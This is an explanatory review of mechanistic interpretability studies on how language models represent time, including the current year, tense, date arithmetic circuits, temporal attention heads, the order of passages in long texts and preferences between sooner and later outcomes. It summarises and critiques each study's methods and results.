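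The researchers also looked for the components that produce the declarative year, using four kinds of prompt, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". They removed the attention or MLP output at a single token across five layers at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for its original answer changed. The important tokens and layers differed between kinds of prompt. The largest effect often came from the first token, whatever it was, probably because attention heads tend to attend to that token when no other token is relevant.

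The paper's conclusion that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism is stronger than its test supports. Removing outputs token by token can miss a mechanism whose position changes with the wording, and the researchers did not report using distributed alignment search here, although it had worked for the associative year. They also seem to have used the base version of OLMo2-7B, which has not yet learned a stable answer, so the search is worth repeating after fine-tuning. The result does support the weaker claim that the two years don't rely on the same pathway, since the associative year depends on a year in the prompt and the declarative prompts don't contain the current year.

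### Can one change both years at once?

The researchers tried to move OLMo2-1B to other years in four ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023, then named the target year in the system prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned it on data with shifted years. In the third and fourth, they edited its weights to change the declarative year and the associative year, respectively. Each table cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

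| Target | System prompt | Shifted data | Edit for declarative year | Edit for associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the system prompt produced the right declarative year in 94.6% of cases and the right associative year in 1.7%. Without the special fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so most of the few correct results occurred because the target was already close to it.

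Shifted data did better for some nearby targets, as the row for 2041 shows, but matched the associative year exactly in only one of eight models. The weight edits are the clearest evidence that the two years are separate, because each edit moved the year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged. The researchers trained the edit for the associative year on which tense goes with which year, in sentences beginning "In [year] he" or "During [year] they", and then tested it on "In [year] there". Its result is a little less remarkable for that reason, since there was not much reason to expect that changing which tense goes with which year would change the answer to "What year is it?"

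Prompting had more mixed results with the newer models in the paper. The table shows how often models gave exactly the right year when given a system prompt.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
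| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* interprets these results as a failure of prompting across model families, which is fair because no model reliably gets both years right. But 53.3% is much higher than 1.7%, and the measure is strict, since an associative year that misses by one counts as a failure. The paper describes the associative year as deep in the model and hard to change, and the declarative year as shallow and easy to change. This account fits OLMo2-1B well but some of the other models badly. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the associative year followed the prompt more often than the declarative year did.

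The right answer is also open to doubt. Suppose the system prompt gives the year as 1988 and the user asks the model to complete "In 2005 there". "Will" is correct if the model is speaking for itself, but "was" is reasonable if it is completing a sentence by an unknown writer, because nearly everyone who has written about 2005 did so afterwards. Larger models may differ from smaller ones in how they interpret the request as well as in what they represent.

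### Steering the tense itself

The associative year depends on which tense the model uses, and tense has its own directions. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied tense together with aspect, the part of grammar that separates "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". English combines three tenses with four aspects. The study used the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and about 1,500 labelled sentences, some of which GPT-4o wrote to fill in rare combinations.

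Linear probes identified tense almost perfectly and aspect nearly as well. This isn't very informative, because the probes already scored above 90% on the embeddings, before the first layer. Words like "will" and "has" indicate the answer directly, just as the name of a month does.

For steering, they calculated a direction for each tense and aspect. If μ is the average activation of past-tense sentences and C describes how those sentences vary among themselves, the direction for the past is

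C⁺μ / ‖C⁺μ‖

where C⁺ is the (pseudo-)inverse of C. It reduces the weight of directions along which past-tense sentences differ a lot from each other, since these are more likely to reflect a sentence's topic than its tense. In Llama, the direction from past to future and the direction from perfect to progressive have a cosine of 0.02, so they are almost perpendicular. Klerings and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents tense and aspect independently. It's compatible with that, but two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically be about as close to perpendicular.

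The intervention is more convincing. While the model wrote a sentence, the researchers added a multiple of the target direction to the activation of the latest token at every step. When the prompt asked for any sentence, this produced a well-formed sentence in the intended tense 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, it worked 66% and 51% of the time. It was harder when the prompt worked against the change, for example by asking the model to repeat a sentence in its original tense, and success ranged from 18% to 73%. The researchers tried different layers and strengths, and all these figures are for the combination that worked best.

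In a few examples that Klerings and colleagues examined by hand, the push worked best just before the verb. One token later it was useless, because the model had already written "is". Qwen also needed a much stronger push than Llama, 100 to 250 compared with 5 to 25, which they attribute to the much larger magnitude of Qwen's activation vectors.

The side effects show that the directions carry more than grammar. When asked three times for a sentence without steering, Llama wrote two about the sun and one about a company's new policy. When steered towards the present tense, it began all three sentences with "I am a 25-year-old". The direction probably includes some of what people tend to write about in the present tense, much as the era vectors of An and colleagues included the style of a period.

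Nobody has tested whether steering the tense changes a model's present year. It would almost certainly change the associative year, because it would make one tense more likely for every year. Suppose the log-odds of "will" over "was" for a year y are 0.5 × (y − 2023), so that the switch comes at 2023. Lowering the log-odds by 2 for every year moves the switch to 2027 without changing how the model links years to tenses. An intervention that changed the model's present year should also change other answers, such as the age it gives for someone born in 1990.

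## What do attention heads do when an answer depends on time?

In the cases researchers have traced, attention heads mostly move information about the date to the token where the model uses it, and MLPs do most of the computation that turns it into an answer. Some heads also transform the information, such as the successor heads that turn Monday into Tuesday. There is weaker evidence for temporal heads, a few heads that supposedly matter for facts that change with the year but not for fixed facts.

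### A war that began in 1732

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the model has to continue with two digits, and any number above 32 makes sense. The score for this prompt is

(total probability of 33 to 99) − (total probability of 00 to 32)

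which runs from −1 to 1. Over 10,000 prompts with different nouns and start years, GPT-2 scored 0.817.

To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with its start year changed to 1701. If a component normally favours end years above 32 when the start year is 1732, giving it 1701 makes it favour those above 01, and the score drops.

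GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0, with 12 heads and one MLP in each. The calculation runs roughly like this:

1. At the final "17", seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32".
2. These heads copy the start year. If we convert their outputs directly into scores for the next token, "32" itself gets the highest score.
3. MLP 8 processes this signal, mostly for the benefit of the MLPs after it.
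4. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above 32. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after 32, which limits how long the war can last.

No single neuron could do the fourth step. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker. But the scores have to jump at 33 for a war that began in 1732 and at 61 for one that began in 1760. Many neurons together can move the jump, for example if a model has one neuron for each end year, active only when the start year is smaller. GPT-2's neurons are less regular than that, but the ten most important ones in MLP 10 add up to a rough version of "greater than".

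To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave 1701 to most of the model and the real start year only to the paths in the circuit. The score was 0.727, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −0.366. So this small set of components is both necessary and nearly sufficient for the task, which a probe could not have shown.

The start years also lie in order in the outputs of the relevant heads. But erasing from these outputs all the information about the year that a linear function could extract only lowered the score to 0.647, so the MLPs can apparently get the year from information that a linear probe would not detect.

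The circuit also handles most of the task when the prompt gives a price range, as in "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", so it is not specific to time. When the prompt says that a war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in "17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year.

### Heads that turn Monday into Tuesday

The heads in the greater-than circuit mostly copy a number. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that also change what they copy. They tested each head without running the whole model, by computing

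scores = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E t)

Here t is a token such as "Monday", W_E gives its embedding, MLP₀ is the first MLP, W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, and W_U converts the result into scores for the next token. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A successor head must pass for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, days, months and letters. Such heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

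In Pythia-1.4B, the input to the successor head contains a feature for each last digit, which can be extracted with a sparse autoencoder. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "twelve", "second" and "February". These are called mod-10 features because each corresponds to a remainder after dividing by 10.

A linear probe trained only on numbers from 0 to 500 gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as number words, Roman numerals, months and days. This is good evidence that the model uses a partly shared code for numbers and months, and it is consistent with the decimal circles that Feucht and colleagues found in month arithmetic. However, the eight errors included January, December, Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

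Gould and colleagues also edited the features. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head produced "eighth", as expected. Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months when the new digit was at least as large as the old one. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger values, and they failed for days and letters. Last digits couldn't fully explain the days anyway, since Sunday is day 7 but is followed by Monday, day 1.

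On ordinary text, counting accounted for 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. The head also completes acronyms, so a label like "successor head" describes only part of what it does.

### Months and numbers share a circuit

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how successor heads work with the rest of the model. Their prompts contained a sequence mixed in with other words. One prompt named three people born in February, March and April, then stopped just before a fourth person's month of birth. Other versions used numerals or number words instead of months.

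In GPT-2 small, the three versions share several components. Head 4 in layer 4 links neighbouring members of a sequence when they are in order, and removing it from the circuit lowered performance by 73% for months and 33% for numerals. Head 11 in layer 7 moves this information to the last token. Head 1 in layer 9, which is also part of the greater-than circuit, attends to the latest member, here "April", and behaves like a successor head.

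Even here, an MLP seems to do most of the counting. For most prompts, the right answer became the model's top prediction only after MLP 9, and removing that MLP reduced performance by over 90%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the successor head may just strengthen the answer or act as a backup.

Llama-2-7B has similar heads. Removing the heads in its sequence circuits broke 96% to 100% of simple continuations, while removing random sets of components broke 3%. Removing the same heads also broke 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% for random sets. So the circuit that continues months is also important for ordinary arithmetic.

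### Searching for temporal heads

Completing "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" requires historical knowledge, unlike the previous tasks, because the model must select one of several presidents it may have learned about. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that make this selection in Llama-2-7b-chat, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini.

They built circuits with heads and MLPs as nodes and scored the edges between them. For a subject s, relation r and year T with the right answer o, the score of an edge e is

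S(e, T) = log p(o | s, r, T) − log p(o | s, r, T, without e)

If the model gives the right president a probability of 0.60 and removing an edge lowers it to 0.50, that edge's score is log(0.60/0.50) ≈ 0.18. If removing another edge lowers it only to 0.57, the score is about 0.05. The circuit keeps edges that score above 0.1, so it would include the first edge but not the second. The edges were ranked with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that compares each prompt with one for a different year. This comparison should favour components that distinguish 2004 from 1999 over those that only identify South Korea.

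The circuits for dated facts covered the teams of two footballers, the presidents of two countries, the chief executives of two companies and the defence budgets of two countries, each in 1999, 2004 and 2009. Other circuits covered four kinds of facts that do not change over time, such as the colour of a fruit's inside or the value of a Roman numeral.

A temporal head is one that appears in almost every circuit for dated facts and in none for fixed facts. Llama-2 has two, head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18, and the other models have one each. These heads attend strongly to the year and the subject words that follow it. A few "backup" heads also qualify if the requirement is loosened to 70% to 80% of the dated circuits. Most MLPs appear in both kinds of circuit, and no head appears only in circuits for fixed facts.

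### What happens without them

Park and colleagues then ablated the temporal heads by setting their output to zero. For dated facts, they measured the probability of the right answer among all candidates from the period, such as every president between 1999 and 2009. For question answering, they used F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, on a trivia test. Each cell shows the score before and after the ablation.

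| Model | Dated facts (%) | Fixed facts (%) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 29.7 / 25.6 | 61.8 / 61.7 | 55.4 / 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 22.4 / 19.8 | 62.7 / 62.6 | 49.7 / 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 / 26.0 | 59.8 / 60.6 | 46.8 / 46.2 |

The pattern is consistent with the heads being specialised for time, but the drops in score are modest. Llama-2 keeps about 86% of its score on dated facts without its temporal heads, so other components must also carry the year or help produce the answer without it.

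The averages also hide large differences between kinds of fact:

| Dated fact | Llama-2 | Qwen1.5 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' teams | 41.9 / 40.0 | 32.4 / 32.0 | 24.4 / 24.8 |
| Presidents | 80.7 / 75.6 | 57.2 / 49.4 | 72.1 / 69.6 |
| Chief executives | 27.5 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 16.6 | 30.8 / 30.7 |
| Defence budgets | 13.5 / 13.3 | 11.5 / 10.3 | 73.7 / 11.5 |
| Top films | 23.1 / 9.4 | 16.7 / 10.8 | 21.4 / 21.6 |
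| GDP | 10.4 / 10.7 | 9.6 / 9.5 | 12.2 / 11.7 |
| Inflation | 10.8 / 9.3 | 10.0 / 10.3 | 13.5 / 11.8 |

Defence budgets account for about 94% of Phi-3's drop. Without them, its average would fall only from 29.1 to 28.4. Phi-3's circuits for defence budgets average two or three nodes and one edge, even after the researchers lowered the threshold. A path from the input through a head to the output needs at least two edges, so these circuits don't explain why the head matters so much for defence budgets. In Llama-2, films account for about half of the drop, which is more encouraging because none of the reported circuits concerned films.

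The scores for GDP and inflation are weak evidence about what the heads do. If the candidates are one value for each of eleven years, random guessing would score about 9%, and the models were already close to that before the ablation.

Two controls would make the result more convincing. The first is to remove randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Park and colleagues don't report doing this, so we don't know how much removing any head in those layers would harm recall of dated facts. The second is to add a year to the prompts for fixed facts, as in "In 2004, the capital of France was". The existing prompts contain no year, so removing a head that only processes years would not be expected to affect the answers. If removing the head still did no harm with a year in the prompt, the head would matter for choosing between answers and not just for processing a year.

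The circuits themselves are also incomplete. Park and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100 with a formula that, apart from an adjustment for signs, is

100 × exp(−d / |B|)

where B is the full model's performance and d is how far the circuit falls short of it. Llama-2's circuits for dated facts average 54.56. A circuit gets that score when it loses about 61% of the model's performance. The greater-than circuit would score about 90 on the same formula, though the two studies measure performance differently. Components outside the circuits must therefore matter a lot for dated facts, and with only eight subjects and three years, the list of temporal heads could change with a different sample.

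### Years without digits

The temporal heads did not appear in the circuits for Roman numerals or for the number of sides of a shape, which suggests that they don't simply respond to numbers. As a further test, Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" and built new circuits. The temporal heads still contributed, but more weakly, and sometimes below the usual threshold. The circuits were also less complete, with a score of 40.3 for presidents.

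This suggests that the heads respond to more than the digits of a year. The evidence would be stronger if removing the heads had also made the model's answers to these prompts worse, but the paper reports only the circuits and the heads' attention patterns.

### Editing the answer

When asked about Russia's president in 2009, Llama-2 wrongly answered Vladimir Putin. Park and colleagues took prompts about 2009 that the model answered correctly, such as one about South Korea, and averaged the value vector of a temporal head at the year. They then added this average to the head's value at the year in the Russian prompt:

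v_new = v + λ · v_source

with λ set to 1, 3 or 6. The answer changed to Dmitry Medvedev, which is correct. They repeated the edit with every head in the model, and head 3 in layer 18 succeeded most often. Qwen's temporal head also came first in its model. These comparisons with all the other heads are better evidence than the ablations. In Phi-3, however, the edit had little effect.

The edit probably only amplifies information the model already has. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so if both prompts begin with "In 2009", the head's value at the year is the same in both. Adding it with λ = 1 doubles it, and λ = 6 makes it seven times as large. So the edit shows that a stronger signal from this head can help the model use a year that is already in the prompt. To test whether the signal specifies *which* year, one could insert the value for 2004 into a prompt about 2009 and see whether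 the model names the president from 2004.

### Time features inside the MLPs

Park and colleagues treated each MLP as one node, so they couldn't find specialised parts inside it. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) used transcoders to look for such parts in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP that reproduces the MLP's output from a small number of active features, much as a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation.

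A search for features in Gemma 2 2B found 31 that were active for every year tested, mostly in layers 4 to 7. Other features were specific to certain years. One in layer 7 responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic, and several in layer 14 respond to people, places and events from particular years. The earlier head-level method found temporal heads in the same model only in layers 0, 2 and 7. This partly replicates the original finding in a new model, but it also shows that a search for heads can miss much of what a search for features finds.

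They then reversed the 31 general features in questions that named a year. For questions about 2020, F1 fell from 0.908 to 0.381. Reversing 31 random features, a control that the study of temporal heads lacks, lowered it to 0.736. Reversing the general features also shifted the model towards the answers it gives when a question asks about the most recent case instead of a year, although many of its answers fitted neither version of the question.

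Adding a year was much harder than removing one. Govindan and colleagues amplified about 40 features for 2020 in questions that didn't mention a year. F1 for the 2020 answers rose from 0.071 to 0.177, about half the model's score when the question names the year.

### Two routes for the year

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced the year itself through four newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid, with the same prompts for another year.

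They first blocked attention from different tokens to the year. Blocking it from the player's name did most damage in the early and middle layers, while blocking it from the last token did most damage later. The year therefore takes two routes:

- **Through the subject.** The model combines the year with the name, so that the vector at "Ronaldo" already favours the team from 2010. Copying this vector into a prompt about 2020 raised the score of the 2010 team and lowered that of the 2020 team, but hardly affected his other teams. A general "2010" vector, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.
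- **Directly to the last token.** Attention heads copy the year there, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one team. Transferring only this signal from one prompt to the other recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers. When the researchers kept the MLPs at the last token from responding, it recovered at most 1%.

The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and most questions involve both. The route through the subject contributes more for political offices (64% to 75%) than for sports teams (20% to 46%).

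The experiments on heads examine how they copy information from the subject's vector to the last token. Niwa and colleagues selected the heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, for example from a person's team to their office. Removing what these heads copied from the subject changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of prompts. Doing the same for the heads most sensitive to the year changed it in 2% to 5%, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads.

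This result may be compatible with temporal heads, because the two studies selected and removed different things. Niwa and colleagues removed only what heads copy from the subject to the last token, and by then the subject's vector already contains the year. A temporal head could still matter by writing the year into that vector earlier, or by carrying the year directly to the last token. The attention patterns in Llama-2 fit the first role, since its temporal heads link the subject to the year. One could test this by blocking each temporal head's attention to the year separately at the subject and at the last token, and comparing how much each block harms the model's answers.

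## How do head-level mechanisms and directions in the activations compare?

Directions and attention heads are often parts of the same mechanism. A direction represents information in the activations, and a head moves some of that information to another token. The clearest example is how Llama-3.1 models recall the order of passages in a long text, because the same researchers found both a direction for position in the text and the head that retrieves it.

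### Which passage came first?

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) removed the dates and chapter numbers from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and put the whole novel into one prompt of about 93,000 tokens. They followed it with two 50-word passages copied from the novel and asked the model which had appeared first. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a bias toward answering "A" could not affect the score.

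A model could solve this task by recalling roughly where each passage appeared, or by working out the order from the plot, since a murder usually comes before its investigation.

For comparison, the researchers recruited 97 members of Goodreads, an online readers' community, who had finished the novel within the previous 30 days. Each judged about ten pairs. People did little better than guessing when the passages were close together but improved as the distance grew. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern and reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance, while the larger model did better than people when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

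This similarity doesn't show that people and models use the same mechanism. The readers had put the book down days earlier, whereas the model can still attend to every word. The comparison could also miss a moderate difference, because the 990 human answers are spread over several distances.

To test whether the models rely on the plot, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks in four different ways. Accuracy hardly changed, with no significant difference at any distance, so the models don't need the plot to put passages in order. The result also reduces the worry that the models had memorised the novel during training, since they are unlikely to have seen the shuffled versions.

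### One head that brings back the position

When the model first processes a passage, every attention head computes a value vector for each token, and later tokens can copy from these vectors. When the passage appears again in the question, the head's output at each quoted token is a weighted average of value vectors. For every head, Pink and colleagues averaged the value vectors over the passage's original tokens and the outputs over its quoted tokens, which gave each passage one vector from its first appearance and one from its quotation.

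For each attention head separately, one study looked for a direction along which the head's vectors follow the order of the text. It used the first principal component of the vectors for a list of 60,000 random English nouns, which has no plot that the component could depend on. A linear probe with a heavy penalty on large weights gave similar results.

They then kept the direction fixed and tested it on the four shuffled novels and a transcript from the House of Commons. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they chose it using the nouns. A reversed order in a new text therefore counted against the head.

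A head scored high overall only if the same direction ordered both the vectors from the first appearance and those from the quotation. Without this requirement, a head could score well just because an earlier layer had already written the position into the quoted tokens.

Value vectors in several layers follow the order of the text, but one head in each model has a far higher overall score than the others. These time-reinstatement heads are L8H11 (head 11 in layer 8) in Llama-3.1-8B and L14H21 in the 70B model. While the model processes a quoted passage, L8H11 puts 64% of its attention on the place where the passage first appeared, and L14H21 puts 39% there.

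In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share the same value vectors, so the other three heads in L8H11's group could copy exactly the same signal. Only L8H11 stands out, so it must differ from the others in where it attends.

Llama models also receive token positions directly, through rotary position encoding. Pink and colleagues switched this encoding off and ran the model on long sequences of random tokens. The stored signal became stronger, and its direction in L8H11 had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the original. These vectors have 128 entries, so two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. The model can still distinguish early tokens from late ones without the encoding, because each token attends only to itself and those before it.

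A model with random weights had little of this signal, with or without rotary encoding, so most of the signal comes from training. This control is important because the same probe for the day of the year did nearly as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. The researchers did not test whether the model could still put passages in order without rotary encoding, because removing it changes the model's output too much for a fair comparison.

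### Removing and amplifying the signal

The direction might still be a harmless by-product, since activations drift steadily along any long text. In this task the drift could itself be the useful signal, because the question is about position. To test whether the model uses it, Pink and colleagues changed the output o of the head along its direction w (which has length 1):

o_new = o + (α − 1)(o·w) w

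They did this only at the tokens of the two quoted passages, so the model processed the novel normally. An α of 0 removes the signal, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it.

Suppose the two passages have values 0.2 and 0.3 along w. With α = 0 both become 0, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. With α = 1.75 they become 0.35 and 0.525, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.175. If later layers compare the two values, a larger gap should make the answer easier to get right. This would also explain why passages close together are hard to order.

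Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 10% to 15% in both models. The paper's heading describes this as a fall to "near-chance". Whether that is accurate depends on the accuracy before the removal, which was close to 50% for neighbouring passages and at least 70% for distant ones. If the average was about 65%, a loss of 10 to 15 percentage points would leave 50% to 55%. Amplifying the signal in L8H11 by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%.

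In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers repeated the removal for every other head, using that head's own direction, and found that only L8H11 was necessary for high accuracy. This is strong evidence because they had chosen L8H11 without using the model's answers. The evidence is less complete for the 70B model, where they tested 180 of its 5,120 heads. Removing the directions of some other heads in that model improved its accuracy.

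They also ran smaller experiments that removed a whole head instead of one direction. Two other models had to order pairs of passages in texts of about 8,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B had to order four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. In the last column, zero is the score expected from guessing.

| Model and task | Before | After | Share of performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, two passages (accuracy) | 0.60 | 0.50 | all |
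| Qwen2.5-7B, two passages (accuracy) | 0.65 | 0.60 | one third |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four passages, 500-word text (Kendall's τ) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four passages, 25,000-word text (Kendall's τ) | 0.31 | 0.11 | 65% |

Head L8H11 seems to matter most in long texts, and the model probably has other ways to track order in short ones. However, removing the head gives weaker evidence about time than removing a single direction. L8H11 is one of the model's main retrieval heads, which find and copy earlier text, so removing it completely could damage more than the position signal.

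The strongest test would be to swap the two passages' values along w. If later layers use this direction to determine the order, the model should reverse its answer. Removing and amplifying the signal show that it affects accuracy, but a swap would test whether the answer depends on the order the signal encodes. It is also unclear whether the signal matters for other tasks, such as recalling what happened in a passage.

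### Choosing between sooner and later outcomes

Temporal preference is the degree to which an agent values outcomes differently depending on when they occur. It isn't one of the five senses of time discussed so far, because it concerns how a model weighs a delay. If an option pays r after a delay t, economists write its value as

V = λ(t) · r

where λ(t) is the weight given to that delay. An agent that chooses $20,000 in six months over $500,000 in ten years gives the longer delay less than 4% of the weight of the shorter one.

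In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components and directions behind choices between short-term and long-term options in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with 36 layers. Some prompts offered sums of money after different delays and gave a time horizon, from one second to five centuries, over which the choice should bring the greatest benefit. Others contrasted short-term and long-term options without mentioning time, such as troubleshooting versus building a company's culture.

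For 71 pairs of money prompts, the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time was replaced with its value from the other prompt in the pair. On a scale where 1 is a complete change in behaviour, replacing the attention output of layer 24 had an effect of about 0.56. The attention output of layer 21 and the MLP outputs of layers 31 and 35 had the next largest effects. Putting the original outputs back into the other run restored less of the behaviour than replacing them had disrupted, so no single component was enough to determine the choice.

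These effects belong to whole attention layers, not individual heads. In a separate analysis that used gradients to estimate the importance of single heads and neurons, even the highest-scoring ones accounted for less than about 1% of the total. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the layer result sparse and the gradient result diffuse. Both can be true, because a layer can have a large effect when its many heads each contribute a little. The prompts also differed between the two analyses.

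The MLPs mattered mainly when the prompts stated a horizon. When both prompts in a pair stated one, changing an MLP could make the model as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Without stated horizons, the largest effect was equivalent to about 1.4 such tokens, and attention in layers 21 and 22 had the most influence. The researchers suggest that the MLPs process the stated horizon, but they had only ten pairs without one.

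Layer 24 also ranked first in a task that didn't involve a preference. The model had to classify goals, such as cooking a warm dinner or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term. The layer may handle time horizons in general, or it may just help to deliver the answer to any question with two options, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Repeating the patching with a choice unrelated to time, such as which of two animals is heavier, could distinguish these explanations. Probes on the same range of layers could also predict the reliability of a chain of reasoning with about 95% accuracy, so these layers aren't used only for time.

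**Directions.** A linear probe distinguished short-term from long-term choices in the prompts without time words. Its accuracy was about 80% at layer 0 and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. It stayed above 95% on prompts with explicit time expressions. Accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, so the probe could not fit just any labels, but it may still have relied on words typical of each choice. The 80% accuracy at layer 0, where the model has combined little information across tokens, suggests that individual words reveal much of the answer.

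Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the model's choices. The effect was largest at layer 22, where the odds of the long-term option rose by a factor of 3.4. If the average odds described a single choice, the probability of the long-term option would rise from 54% to 80%. In longer answers, the model moved from dealing with immediate problems towards strategy. So the direction affects behaviour, but it may represent the difference between strategic and urgent work rather than time. Adding the direction even more strongly made the text worse.

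Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22 and only weakly in layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. A plausible explanation is that the attention layers with the largest effects, 21 and 24, come before layer 26, so steering at layer 26 can't change what they copy.

### Does attention turn a deadline into a choice?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also followed the stated horizon through the prompt. When they projected the activations onto a few principal components, the horizons lay in order from seconds to centuries. At the end of the user's message, the activations were arranged by horizon, but those for the model's two possible choices still overlapped. They separated over the next few tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The outputs of the attention layers changed in the same way, and the researchers conclude that attention converts the horizon into a preference.

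The evidence for a conversion is weaker than it looks. The horizon in the prompt influences the choice, so activations that contain only the horizon can partly separate the choices. By the last of these tokens, the choices were separable even at layer 0. By then the model can have done little more than combine the words of the prompt, so it's unlikely to have made a decision. Attention could also be copying a preference that MLPs computed at earlier tokens.

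The researchers also report that the direction for the horizon reverses sign between positions in the prompt. If they fitted the principal components separately at each position, some of these reversals could be arbitrary. Pink and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the sign in advance.

The model's behaviour also suggests that the ordered horizons matter little. In one test it had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one, two or five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. With the two-year deadline, swapping them changed its answer in every pair. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time.

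It isn't even clear that there is one stable preference to locate. Economists often describe human choices with the formula

V = r / (1 + kt)

where t is in days and a higher k means more impatience. On a standard questionnaire, Qwen3-4B behaved as if k were 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people in a control group. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $80 today to the model and about $43 to a typical person. But when the researchers varied the later payment to find the point where the model switched, its average k was 0.076. The model therefore looked more patient than people by one method and less patient by the other.

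### Comparing the two accounts

| | Attention heads | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers locate | A component that works with the same weights on every prompt | A line or subspace in the activations, usually at particular layers and tokens |
| Where the information is stored | In the vectors of the tokens that the head attends to | In the activation under study |
| How it moves | The attention weights determine which tokens the head copies from | The direction alone doesn't show this |
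| Usual causal test | Set the head's output to zero, or replace it with the output from another prompt | Remove, swap or add a value along the direction |
| Effect size | From a few percentage points for temporal heads to most of the above-chance performance for L8H11 in a long text | From almost nothing for the timers to redirecting most answers for order in a list |
| Specificity | The same head may do unrelated jobs | The direction may include correlated content, such as style or urgency |
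| How the account can fail | Other heads compensate, or a different set of prompts picks out different heads | A probe can read the information but the model doesn't use it, or steering creates unnatural activations |

The effect sizes are hard to compare because the interventions measure different things. Removing a component shows how much the model normally depends on it, while adding a vector shows how far someone can shift the model's behavior, perhaps well beyond its normal range.

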